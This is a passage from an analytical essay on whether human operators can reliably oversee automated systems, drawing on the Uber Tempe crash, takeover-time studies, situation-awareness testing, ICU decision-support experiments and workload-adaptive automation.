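| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
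| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber's car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

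Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check and the operator time to act, but the software didn't tell the operator that it had begun. If braking within the permitted limit could not prevent a collision after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Its limits also meant that braking would take 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency.

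NTSB calculated that the operator would have had about two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The lower figure is measured from the end of a bend, 74 metres before the point of impact. At the speed and braking force in the report, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so it could have travelled another 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, before braking. NTSB's own figure from this point is a more cautious 1.9 seconds, because it subtracts the whole stopping time even though a braking car covers less ground each second. The crash therefore fits the timing condition, because an operator who was watching could probably have met it, but one who looked up a second before impact could not.

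The operator had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

### What the company had removed

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's set-up switched both off whenever the test software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its automatic braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test by Thatcham Research,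 the same model also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a greatly reduced speed.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave that job to the driver, using a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The change also removed someone who could have noticed the pedestrian or the driver's phone.

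A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

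The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

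The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber faced no criminal charge. This looks much like Elish's moral crumple zone, although the operator had broken a clear rule and was not blamed simply for being nearest to the accident.

Her use of the phone also complicates the case as evidence for the sceptics, because she chose to watch television, whereas Mackworth's participants missed signals they were trying to see. The NTSB nevertheless calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. A sceptic can add that a safety layer has to work with the people a company actually employs, and that at least 18 others had also used their phones.

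### Designing without credit for the operator

Sceptics would give unaided monitoring no credit in a safety calculation. If a controller causes a dangerous event every 1,000 hours and the target is one accident every 10,000 hours, the designer must get the tenfold reduction from something other than the operator's attention. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

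Reducing the hazard itself is often the best way to make up for unreliable human oversight. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) uses a standard ranking of safety measures called the hierarchy of controls. Eliminating a hazard comes first, followed by substituting a safer method, engineering controls such as alarms, procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Telling an operator to pay attention is near the bottom. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph instead of 45, which cuts the braking distance by about 70 percent whether or not anyone is watching. A grid company cannot eliminate storms, but it can similarly run its lines further below their limits, though this makes electricity more expensive.

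Sceptics would count an operator as a safeguard only after seeing evidence. Johnsen and Park recommend human readiness levels, a scale for judging before deployment whether a system is ready for the people who will use it. But convincing evidence takes a lot of work. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators miss no more than one failure in ten, a company needs to see them catch 29 in a row, and for no more than one in a hundred, it needs 299.

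These tests must also come as a surprise after a long quiet period. If each takes a four-hour shift, 299 tests require almost 1,200 hours. Running many in one afternoon would take less time, but it would keep participants alert. Uber's training had this weakness because its operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies. This tested whether they knew how to react, but not whether they would still be watching on their seventy-third trip.

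The remaining proposal would place duties on the organisation. Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, and to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking, ended the one-second pause, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Someone still has to watch the road, but the design no longer depends on one person doing so without help.

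### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that people don't have to lose control as machines do more. He treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a design can score highly on both. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture. A hospital pump can let patients give themselves pain relief while the device prevents an overdose.

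The examples are convincing, but the people in them have a quite different task from the operator in Tempe. The photographer starts the action, sees the result at once and can take another picture, and doesn't have to watch the camera for hours in case it fails. Shneiderman therefore answers the claim that automation must push people aside, but he doesn't show that people can monitor it. His idea would suit a grid controller whose operator sets the loading limits, reserves a line for a repair crew and chooses between plans, while an automatic layer deals with sudden overloads.

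### Meaningful human control

Johnsen and Park defend *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. They define it as people's ability to control a system, including its technology and organisation, to avoid accidents, given what humans can and cannot do. They agree with the sceptics that having a person at a screen is not the same as having control, but they think designers can create the conditions for it.

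Their main tool is *task analysis*. Designers list each safety-critical task, the information and decisions it involves, and the time it takes. They then use the list to design displays and procedures, decide how many people are needed, and plan their training. In Tempe, such an analysis would have shown that one person had to watch the road but also look away from it to use a tablet, and that the software's alert could come too late for anyone to act on.

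Johnsen and Park would not blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. A common alarm standard allows for about six high-priority alarms an hour, or ten minutes each. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 decided what to do in two minutes, which Johnsen and Park regard as an exceptional minimum. Johnsen and Park exempt driving because it is more structured, but by their figures, operators could not intervene in time in many of the fast failures that worry sceptics.

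Johnsen and Park's best evidence that the approach works is aviation, which combines extensive automation, human pilots and a very low accident rate. But aviation also has strict regulation, long training and two pilots in the cockpit, and few employers will pay for all of these. Johnsen and Park base their recommendations on literature, accident reports and discussions with experts, and do not compare plants that followed the recommendations with plants that did not. They also report that when Norway's petroleum regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation passed without remarks, although guidance had existed for many years. A sceptic could therefore accept every recommendation without assuming that companies will carry them out.

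### How far the sceptical argument reaches

The case against relying on human oversight is strongest when the operator has to spot a rare failure without an alert and correct it within seconds. It is weaker when something draws the operator's attention to the problem. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. One routine handover proves little, but it shows that the same distracted operator could respond to a prompt. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

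This view is weaker still when people have time and an active job. Bainbridge herself concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Engineers who set a controller's limits or investigate a shutdown before allowing a restart don't have to stay alert through hours of monitoring or take over within seconds. Saghafian and colleagues similarly describe oversight as active management that includes adjusting the system. Such work can still fail, as it did at Uber, where supervisors had months to review the recordings but mostly didn't.

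Accident reports also make operators look worse than they are, because a successful intervention rarely leads to an investigation. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was not designed to expect. Some of those operators may well have prevented an accident, but the report does not count such cases. Assuming that monitoring adds no safety is therefore a cautious rule for designers who have not measured its effect, but the real effect may be well above zero.

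## Can a display restore the operator's understanding in time?

The distracted operator in Tempe had responded to an earlier prompt within seconds. Engineers who want to keep a person in charge of a learned controller hope to build on responses like this, and they argue that a good display could regain the operator's attention and show what is happening before time runs out. But people can take hold of a steering wheel without understanding the situation, and researchers have measured how fast people take the wheel far more often than how fast they understand what is happening.

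### How long a takeover takes

Most of the measurements come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range comes from what the researchers asked people to do. Participants told to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average (De Winter and colleagues, 2016). Drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds (Politis and colleagues, 2018). Across all the experiments, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little or no danger of a collision. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much hurry the person feels,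 and Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the ones most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. An experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) shows how much this matters. Younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, then

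σ² = ln(1 + (1.79 / 3.61)²) = 0.22 and μ = ln 3.61 − σ² / 2 = 1.17

The slowest 5% of drivers would need more than e^(μ + 1.645σ) = 7.0 seconds, and the slowest 1% would need more than 9.6 seconds. If a designer allowed only the average time, about 40% of drivers would not have enough time.

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers who expected trouble, so the lower real-car average may not apply to someone who has watched a reliable controller for months.

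### Acting before understanding

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some time it until the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues time it until the first deliberate input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way.

The time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, but the time to their first deliberate input does change. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to make that input in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They presumably spent the extra time working out where the other cars were.

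Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation, because someone may brake first and look for the hazard afterwards. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Zeeb and colleagues to argue that takeover time alone doesn't determine safety, because the quality of a takeover also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. The Swiss operators of 2003 likewise acted before they knew how much time they had.

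Takeover time is therefore a poor substitute for the left side of the timing condition. It includes the time people take to notice and begin acting, but not the time they would have needed for any part of understanding and deciding that they skip.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) came closer to measuring understanding in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed people short animated clips of traffic and then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Accuracy improved with longer clips and levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Reviews of takeover experiments give similar figures. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) thought 10 seconds was enough.

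Ten seconds is probably a lower limit for the control room. A driver can see the hazard through the windscreen and has met similar ones before, but a grid operator has to infer the problem from numbers on a screen and may never have seen that combination of failures.

### Testing what an operator knows

Mica Endsley developed the best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask the operator questions about all three levels. In the running example, they might ask which line carries the heaviest load, why its load has risen, and which line would overload next if that one disconnected. They compare the answers with the simulator's data.

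The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique freezes a simulation and asks operators about the situation, which tests what they know rather than how well informed they feel. Its main weakness is that the freeze interrupts the task and makes people answer from memory, although a real operator could look the answer up. The Situation Present Assessment Method avoids this by asking questions while the simulation continues. A third method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate their own awareness afterwards. It is easy to use, but operators who missed something important may not know that they missed it.

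The freeze method could measure how long operators take to regain understanding, which is the figure required for the timing condition. Researchers would send an alert and then freeze the simulation after 10 seconds for some operators, a minute for others and five minutes for the rest. The share of correct answers at each delay would show how quickly a display restores understanding. Comparing two displays this way would show how much time the faster one saves.

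Operators lose more understanding when automation does more of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A learned controller that relieves overloaded lines by itself both selects and carries out actions, so its display has to restore more of the operator's understanding than the display of a tool that only reports its findings.

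### What to show at each level

Endsley's three levels also give a designer a way to decide what belongs on the screen.

- *Perceiving.* The operator needs the current load and limit of each line in trouble, the lines out of service, and the age of the readings. The display must also make clear whether the controller, an automatic safety layer or the operator is in control. Uber's car began a one-second pause in braking without telling anyone.
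- *Understanding.* The display should give the likely cause, what the controller is doing about it, and how confident the controller is. Confidence is useful only if it matches the results. Of all the actions that the controller rates at 90 percent, about nine in ten should work.
- *Foreseeing.* The operator needs to know what will happen if nobody acts, what each remedy would achieve, and how much time is left. The predictions should come with the forecast behind them, because some of the switching actions that Fuxjäger and colleagues tested made overloads worse when the wind changed.

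The time left deserves particular care. A countdown to the moment when the line disconnects may give the operator a false sense of security, because a slow remedy has to begin well before then. The useful deadline for each remedy is

latest start = time of disconnection − time the remedy takes

A display can show one recommended remedy or several to choose from. GridOptions, the tool that offers grid operators several plans, shows evidence for and against each one. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, this should reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust, because operators have to use their own expertise rather than simply accept or reject what the software proposes. Comparing several plans may also take longer than judging one.

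### A sample alert

Suppose line 9 fails at 14:00 and line 12 takes over its load. Line 12 will disconnect at 14:15. The controller finds no switching action that solves the problem, so it calls the operator immediately. With invented figures, the alert might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Problem | Line 12 at 110% of its limit. Disconnects at 14:15. |
| Cause | Line 9 failed at 14:00. Line 12 took over its load. |
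| Controller | Waiting for you. Best action found leaves line 12 at 104%. |
| Confidence | Low. Few similar cases in training. |
| If nobody acts | Line 12 disconnects and line 15 rises to 125%. |
| Option A | Ask the neighbouring control room to cut imports. Line 12 falls to 92%. Takes 10 minutes. Call by 14:05. |
| Option B | Reduce wind output in the north. Line 12 falls to 99%. Takes 2 minutes. Start by 14:13. Overload returns if demand rises. |

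In the earlier version of this example, option A took 22 minutes without the alert. The alert removes the five-minute wait for the display to refresh, but the remaining 17 minutes are still two over the line's limit. To use option A, the operator has to understand the problem and decide within five minutes instead of seven. Stating the cause and the options may well save those two minutes, though only a test with operators could confirm it.

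The alert takes roughly half a minute to read, which is acceptable here but would be too slow to be useful in a car. It also depends on the controller having identified the right problem. In the 2021 grid competition, the two best controllers usually seem to have named the wrong area in their alarms. A confident explanation that points to the wrong line could delay the operator more than an alarm with no explanation, because the operator must first discover the error.

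### Intensive care: advice from a learned policy

Some of the best evidence on whether people notice bad advice comes from hospitals. The background is the AI Clinician, a policy that researchers trained on hospital records with Q-learning. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

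Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked this policy against four hazards that clinical experts had helped to define. These included giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and giving almost no treatment to a patient whose blood pressure was low. They then added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy.

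| Who chose the doses | Hazardous decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, according to the records | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician retrained with penalties | 18,929 |

The retrained policy chose 12 percent fewer hazardous doses than the clinicians did. But no patient received the doses it chose, and the clinicians may have had good reasons for theirs that aren't in the records. For instance, some patients with a brain injury need high blood pressure.

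The penalties also left almost 19,000 recommendations that were hazardous by the researchers' own definition. The definition sets explicit thresholds for blood pressure and dose, so ordinary software could flag every such recommendation on the doctor's screen. Such a warning would be more dependable than relying on the doctor to notice, although it would miss hazards that nobody had defined.

### Intensive care: would a doctor stop it?

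*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how often doctors notice unsafe recommendations. The study put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a patient chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor examined six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses for each. A screen then displayed a recommendation, and the doctor could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

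The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor, instead of taking them from the AI Clinician or any other learned policy. They told the doctors this only afterwards. The unsafe recommendations were for extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with raised blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where a doctor let the advice through but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the advice, but the experiment didn't include that step.

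If only 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors intervening at the measured rates would stop about 8 of them. They would also stop 287 of the 990 safe ones, so fewer than 3 percent of their interventions would be against unsafe advice. Some of the other interventions might be reasonable, because nobody knows the ideal doses and the doctors' own choices varied widely. In the experiment, a third of the advice was unsafe, which is much more than a hospital should tolerate. Doctors who found that the machine was nearly always right might become slower to object.

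The result probably overstates how effective human oversight is for other reasons too. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses are easier to spot than subtle errors, so the true detection rate may be lower. The doctors also faced no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned per patient. Each had chosen doses before seeing the advice, so they had something to compare it with. An operator who returns to a screen during an alarm has no earlier decision to compare, and may take the controller's diagnosis as a starting point.

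The doctors changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of cases after seeing the advice. A colleague's opinion usually had less effect. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's decision about whether to stop the advice. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave up their objection and let an unsafe recommendation go ahead.

### Where the doctors looked

The screen offered four explanations of each recommendation:

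- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, in words, as a difference between Q-values
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five measurements that had influenced the advice most
- the three most influential examples from the training data

The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking recordings looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the advice was unsafe. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations or go back to the monitor or the chart to find out what was wrong. Festor and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that explanations protect people from unsafe advice.

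The doubt is reasonable, but the experiment can't settle it, because all the doctors had the explanations on the screen and there was no group without them for comparison. A doctor who sees an absurd dose also has little need to read why the machine chose it. Explanations would matter more for a dose that is wrong but plausible, but the experiment included no such doses.

The explanations can also be accurate without helping the doctor catch a mistake. The doctor can see from the difference in Q-values how strongly the policy prefers one dose, and a small difference usefully shows that another dose would do almost as well. But a policy with an incomplete reward can strongly prefer a bad action. The explanation then reports that preference accurately and gives the doctor no reason to suspect a mistake.

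### Support in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* included advice from a real learned controller in its experiment. Forty-seven graduate students of chemical engineering handled three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. One group had only written procedures on the screen. The other also had a box that showed the probable fault, often before an alarm sounded, and a shortened procedure.

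The advice came from a probabilistic model and a reinforcement learning controller. The model, which engineers had built from the plant's physical equations, identified the fault and a suitable range for the control setting. The controller then calculated an exact value. If this value fell outside the range, the display showed only the range. The participant always made the final adjustment, so the check worked like a shield on the advice rather than on the control action.

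Participants with the support reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and had fewer alarms. They also set the controls more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the consequences of the emergencies, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about equally severe in both groups.

The group with the support was less aware of the situation, scoring lower on questions during the emergencies and on self-ratings afterwards. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists increased awareness as a benefit. People who follow a short instruction solve the problem sooner, but they probably miss what they would have learned about the plant by working through a long procedure.

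The advantage also shrank when several alarms arrived together. Participants then followed the suggested values less precisely, and their workload rose, partly because the ideal setting for the reactor's cooling kept changing and they had to copy each new value by hand. A display is a poor tool for this task, because copying values faster helps only if the values are trustworthy, and in that case software should apply them within safe limits.

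The experiment did not test the most important safety question, which is whether operators would notice a wrong diagnosis or a dangerous setting within the permitted range. The researchers treated the controller's suggestions as the best possible ones throughout, so participants who followed them did well. Experienced operators might also behave differently from students. When the researchers compared a few participants closely, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures to the advice.

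### Advice in the operator's own style

Giving operators advice that resembles their own decisions can also save time. Air traffic researchers call this resemblance *strategic conformance*. In a test described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they received advice that they were told came from a computer, but it was a disguised replay of either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. They accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster.

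MAHALO, a European research project, extended the idea by training machine-learning software on the decisions of individual controllers. It then varied how closely the software's advice matched a controller's style and how much the display explained.

Familiar advice can clearly shorten the time to decide, but whether it makes people safer is less certain. Both kinds of replay were solutions that a trained controller had considered good enough to use, so accepting them faster did no harm in that test, but it would be dangerous if the advice were wrong. Software that imitates an operator may also share that operator's blind spots, which the operator would be the least likely person to notice.

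A further difficulty is that a learned controller may be valuable because it finds solutions that people would not. Making it imitate the operator would give up this advantage. A compromise would be for the controller to choose the familiar solution when two are almost equally good and to mark unusual ones clearly, so that the operator knows when to look more closely.

### What helps within seconds

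When an operator has only seconds to take over, how an alert is delivered matters more than what it explains. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, a sound or a vibration shortened takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request. The estimate comes from at most five studies, but the effect is large. At 10 m/s a car travels 14 metres in that time, more than its braking distance of 10 metres.

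Other changes had effects of a similar size:

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

How quickly an operator regains understanding depends mostly on their situation and practice, not on the display. A sound can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, and a single word can trigger a response they have rehearsed, but they have no time to read about causes or compare options. If the right response depends on understanding something new, the display will probably fail, and an automatic layer has to keep the system safe in the meantime.

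An operator needs minutes to use the cause, the forecast and the choice of remedies, so displaying them suits the grid better than the road, provided the alert arrives early. But Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers also go worse when drivers receive far more time than they need, partly because a very early request can look like a false alarm. A display can reduce this problem by showing the reason for the early request, such as a forecast that line 12 will overload in 20 minutes.

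### When an explanation only makes people more willing to agree

The evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice is weak, although designers often expect them to do this as well as help people trust good advice. Festor and colleagues cite studies of medical imaging in which explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. In the chemical plant, participants who reported that the exact control value increased their trust also tended to react faster, although its precision gave them no way to check whether it was right. Trust ratings also need some caution. One participant who ignored the advice and failed gave the system a high score, perhaps wishing they had followed it.

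Information that an operator can check against the plant should be more useful than an account of the controller's internal reasoning. If the sample alert gives the failure of line 9 as the cause, the operator can look at line 9. If it predicts that line 12 will reach 112 percent within two minutes, the operator will soon know whether the prediction was correct. A list of the measurements that influenced the controller's decision can't be checked this way.

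To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to include advice that is wrong but believable, and count how often people reject safe advice separately from how often they accept unsafe advice. A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in unsafe treatments. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 recommendations from before are unsafe, and that without a new explanation doctors accept 71 percent of the safe advice and 17 percent of the unsafe advice, as in the simulation. With the explanation, suppose they accept 85 percent and 30 percent. The share of correct decisions rises from 71 to 85 percent, but the number of unsafe treatments that reach patients also rises, from about 2 to 3.

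## Does adjusting requests to the operator's workload help?

A forecast that line 12 will overload in 20 minutes is useful only if the operator has time to read it. The attention budget in the grid competition and the target rate in ThriftyDAgger both limit how often a controller sends requests for help, but neither accounts for how busy the operator is at that moment. *Adaptive automation* changes how much it does, or how often it interrupts, based on the operator's state or the task. It might hold back minor requests during an emergency and hand some work back to the operator on a quiet night.

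Adjusting requests to the operator's workload requires a computer that can estimate that workload while the operator is working. The adjustment also has to help more than a timetable or a fixed rule would, which researchers have tested much less often.

### Measuring workload as it happens

The NASA-TLX questionnaire can't be used to adjust a live system, because people fill it in after the task and it gives one score for the whole session. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016), trainee air traffic controllers rated a 15-minute session that began with light traffic and ended with heavy traffic, so the ratings could not show when the work became too much. Asking more often would add to their workload. The version used in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019)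 also has people make 15 pairwise comparisons of the six scales.

Several other measures are available while the person works. The delays here are rough:

| Measure | Delay | What can go wrong | Burden on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task counts, such as open alarms and calls | Almost none | They ignore how hard each task is | None |
| Secondary task, such as answering an occasional tone | A minute or more, to collect several answers | People may neglect it for other reasons | High, because it is extra work |
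| Gaze and pupil size | Seconds | A brighter screen also shrinks the pupils, and people can look without understanding | Low, with a camera on the desk |
| Heart rate and its variability | Tens of seconds to minutes | Movement, stress and caffeine affect it too | A chest strap or wristband |
| Brain signals from the scalp | About 30 seconds | Speech and movement distort them, and each person needs calibration | A cap with electrodes |

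Software could also wait until the operator's performance drops before adjusting its requests. Di Flumeri and colleagues object that the operator is already impaired by then, and that an operator who supervises automation does so little that there is hardly any performance to measure.

The most ambitious experiments use brain signals. Aricò and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and divided the recording into overlapping two-second windows. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head usually grow stronger and alpha waves further back grow weaker. The software calculated a weighted sum of the strengths of the relevant signals, averaged it over 30 seconds, and classified the workload as high if the average exceeded a threshold. It had learned each person's weights from three minutes each of easy and hard traffic.

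In calibration, the method classified about 75 percent of windows correctly. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 6 minutes in an hour, and the method is right 75 percent of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded. It would flag 4.5 of those 6 minutes, but also 13.5 of the other 54, so three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. Averaging over 30 seconds should reduce these errors but adds delay. Fifteen seconds after a sudden jump in workload, half of the readings in the average still come from before the jump.

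The software also discarded windows that movement had distorted. A busy operator talks and moves more, so the workload estimate may be based on the least data when the workload is highest. Task counts avoid this problem because a computer can count waiting requests before the operator has opened any of them.

### Switching by the clock or by performance

Adaptive automation can switch on and off by a timetable instead of measuring workload. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested this approach with participants who did a control task while monitoring a second display. Automation helped with the control task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level, and the researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

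The share of time that was automated mainly affected workload. When it was higher, people had attention to spare and monitored the second display better. The level of automation mattered more for the control task itself. People performed best at low levels and had the best situation awareness at intermediate levels, but the better awareness did not come with better performance or less workload. A designer who adjusts only how much of the time the system helps may therefore reduce operators' workload without improving their understanding.

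Parasuraman (2009) reports a test in which people supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and automation turned on when their accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Compared with manual control, constant automation improved change detection and reduced workload, and this adaptive automation improved both significantly more. The comparison with constant automation supports adapting better than a comparison with no help would. But this kind of trigger responds only after the operator has started to miss things, which may be too late on an overloaded grid.

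### Brain signals in busy airspace

Aricò and colleagues tested their workload index on 12 students who were finishing three years of training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with adaptation and one without. With adaptation on, when the index was high, the radar screen showed only critical alarms and hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector. It also highlighted the aircraft that was calling and made collision warnings easier to spot.

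The adaptation switched on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic (p = 0.04), and participants worked faster with it (p = 0.045). In heavy traffic, the brain index was lower with adaptation than without (p = 0.04). The difference in NASA-TLX scores was not significant (p = 0.068), although the researchers cite the questionnaire as confirmation that workload fell.

These results are fragile. The researchers made four comparisons of the brain index, and none reached p < 0.0125, the threshold a standard correction for four tests would require. They measured performance by the time taken for interactions such as opening a menu or choosing a waypoint, adjusted for the number of aircraft. This measure did not count errors or aircraft that came too close together. Some of the researchers had patented the classifier and worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field.

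Aricò and colleagues also didn't test a scenario with the improved display on throughout. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling may be useful in any traffic, in which case the display could stay on and controllers wouldn't need to wear an electrode cap. They argue that constant help could leave controllers with too little to do, but they didn't test this.

Other evidence is limited. Aricò and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Abbass and colleagues (2014), in which four experts used a system that adapted based on brain signals and traffic data. The experts thought they performed better, but the difference was not significant.

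### A robot that learns when to ask

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that decides at each step whether a robot exploring unfamiliar ground should continue or alert its remote operator. The operator can place a waypoint on the robot's map to guide it out of trouble.

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy with *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the algorithm learns from recordings and can't try out actions. The recordings came from 134 simulated runs through tunnel-like spaces, with extra interventions simulated from the behaviour of 27 earlier users. An algorithm that can't experiment may overrate an action that is rare in its data, so the researchers used a form of Q-learning that lowers the estimated value of such actions.

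The policy's inputs were the robot's recent movements, its progress, the obstacles around it and the time since the last alert. The same neural network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. The reward had these parts:

- *Exploration.* +1 for a step that covered new ground, and −1 for one that did not.
- *An alert that led to useful help.* 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the increase in explored area.
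- *An alert that led to useless help.* −1.
- *An alert that nobody answered.* −1 if the robot made progress anyway, and +1 if it stayed stuck.

If Δ is in square metres, help that opens up 1 square metre earns a reward of 8.3, and help that opens up 5 earns 10.9. The maximum is 11, so the reward only weakly favours very useful help over moderately useful help.

More importantly, the reward doesn't penalize taking up the operator's time, and no input measures how busy the operator is. An alert even earns a point if an overloaded operator ignores it and the robot stays stuck. The policy therefore adapts to the robot's need for help and the likely benefit, but not to the operator's workload.

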